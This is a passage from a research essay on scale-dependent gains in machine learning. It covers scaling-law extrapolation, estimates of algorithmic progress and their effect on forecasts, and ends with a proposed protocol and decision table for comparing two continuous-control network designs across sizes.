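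With real scaling laws, the shape of the curve is also uncertain. Lourie and colleagues extrapolated successfully over about an order of magnitude, but further out, laws fitted to different samples of runs diverged. Much of the disagreement came from the irreducible error, the E in the loss formula, which is hard to estimate before the curve begins to flatten. Assumptions about this error also affected which design was predicted to be better beyond the tested sizes. Post-Norm eventually overtook Pre-Norm when each design had its own irreducible error, but Pre-Norm stayed ahead when they shared one.

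Even a near-perfect fit may not show which curve is right. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports close fits for both the S-shaped curve of Khatri and colleagues and a straight line in the logarithm of compute. The two must diverge at large enough compute, because only the S-shaped curve has a ceiling. The interaction model at the start of this section is also a straight line in log size, so it can describe a bounded score only over a limited range of sizes.

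The best extrapolation method can depend on the kind of model. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) compared ways of choosing small runs and extrapolating from them, and tested their predictions at 20 times the compute of the largest run allowed in the search. No combination was best for both language models and models that match images with text. With one method of choosing runs, a formula in parameters and data predicted the loss of the image-text models much better than a simple power law in compute, but the power law was more accurate for the language models. The benchmark replaces real training with a statistical model fitted to thousands of saved checkpoints, so a hundred evaluations of language models take 17 seconds instead of about 3,500 GPU-hours. However, the statistical model's errors affect the results.

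Khatri and colleagues have come closest to a complete comparison. For language models learning mathematics by RL, they changed one part of their best recipe at a time, fitted a curve to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of each run, and checked it against the next 8,000. Three repetitions of the full recipe gave a margin of about ±0.02 for the estimated ceiling. The 0.09 difference from higher numerical precision is therefore convincing, but a difference of 0.02 could be noise. The margin comes from only one recipe, and less stable recipes may vary more.

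Their results also show why a test must account for the rest of the agent. Higher precision helped a lot in the original recipe, but removing it from the final recipe made little difference. Runs with larger batches and longer answers learned more slowly at first but reached higher scores later, so a short test would have led them to reject both changes.

### What scale-dependent gains do to forecasts

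Forecasters face the same question about c when they estimate how quickly AI algorithms improve. They often express an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to match an older method. They can multiply this gain into a forecast only if it is the same at every scale, because a gain that grows with scale depends on how much compute developers will have.

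*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. Its fits to published results suggested that changes in scaling exponents, which would make gains depend on model size, were negligible. Gundlach and colleagues disagree, based on new training experiments. They estimate a total gain of less than 100-fold for small models and about 3,360-fold when extrapolating to 2023 compute. Small changes in the estimated exponents would considerably alter the extrapolated figure.

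Even at a single model size, multiplying gains from separate tests can give a misleading estimate of their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues tested individual improvements whose gains multiply to 21.7, but combining the improvements gave a gain of only 7.9.

The choice of baseline can change a forecast. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency appears to improve by about 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but the gain over an ordinary transformer is a constant factor of 2. The gain over the LSTM would continue to rise as long as the models kept growing, even if nobody invented anything new.

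If most gains depend on scale, limits on chips or energy would also slow algorithmic progress, and large developers would benefit more from new methods than small ones.

The effect on forecasts of automated AI research is harder to judge, because whether c matters depends on what is being forecast. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that if algorithmic progress depends on scale, better algorithms may add much more capability at large compute budgets than at small ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them. In that case, automating research could rapidly improve algorithms, but capability would not improve as much until developers had built more computing capacity. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how cheaper AI systems catch up with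 the leading ones, concludes that including changes in scaling exponents would not alter its results.

### A protocol

The following plan would test a claim about two networks for continuous control. Its numbers are suggestions meant to keep the study feasible for a well-equipped research group.

| Decision | Choice before the main runs |
|---|---|
| Claim | The average c is positive, and growth of at least 40 points (out of 1,000) per tenfold increase in parameters would matter in practice |
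| Tasks | 20 tasks with varied bodies and goals, none used to develop either design, and none near the floor or ceiling in pilot runs |
| Sizes | 1, 3 and 10 times the default, changing width alone or depth alone, with 30 times held out |
| Matching | Equal parameters and environment steps in the main test, with compute recorded so that a second analysis can match on it |
| Tuning | 16 random settings for each design at each size, on 4 separate tasks |
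| Final runs | 5 new seeds per task, design and size |
| Metric | Average score over the last tenth of training, with c calculated separately for each task |
| Prediction | Ranges for the gap at 30 times the default, both for steady growth and for no growth |

Sixteen settings would have been too few for tuning the smallest language models that Lourie and colleagues studied. Researchers comparing two designs should therefore plot each design's best tuning score against the number of settings tried. If the score is still rising at 16 for either design, they should try more settings for both.

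The test needs 200 final runs at each of the four sizes, or 800 in all, plus 512 tuning runs. If a default run takes one GPU-hour and the time grows in proportion to the parameters, the total is about 14,400 GPU-hours, about two thirds of it at the held-out size. This is a realistic scale, since Trumpp and colleagues used more than 20,000 GPU-hours in their study of image resolution. Atari would take far more compute. Agarwal and colleagues cite more than 1,000 GPU-days for 5 runs on each of 50 or more games, or roughly 4 GPU-days per run. At that rate, the 600 final runs at the three smaller sizes would take about 2,400 GPU-days, even if larger networks trained as fast as small ones.

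If the spread is 40 points between tasks and 50 between seeds, as assumed earlier, s would be about 60 and the interval would extend about 28 points each way. The study would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average growth of 40 points. If money is short, cutting seeds is better than cutting tasks. Going from 5 seeds to 2 raises the standard error from 13 points to 18, while going from 20 tasks to 8 saves the same number of runs but raises it to 21.

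The researchers should also agree in advance on how to read the outcome.

| Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The interval for c is above zero, the favoured design improves with size, and the held-out gap fits growth better than no growth | The benefit grows on tasks of this kind, up to the held-out size |
| The interval is above zero, but the alternative gets worse and the favoured design hardly improves | Baseline collapse, so compare each design at its own best size |
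| The interval is above zero, but the held-out gap is clearly below the range predicted by growth | The benefit grew over the tested sizes, but the trend did not continue |
| The interval includes zero and lies entirely below 40 | Any average growth is too small to matter |
| The interval includes both zero and 40 | Undecided |

A group that can run experiments on only two tasks can still contribute by publishing the score of every run, as Agarwal and colleagues recommend. If ten groups tested the same two designs at the same sizes on different pairs of tasks, their combined results would provide the twenty values of c that the test needs.
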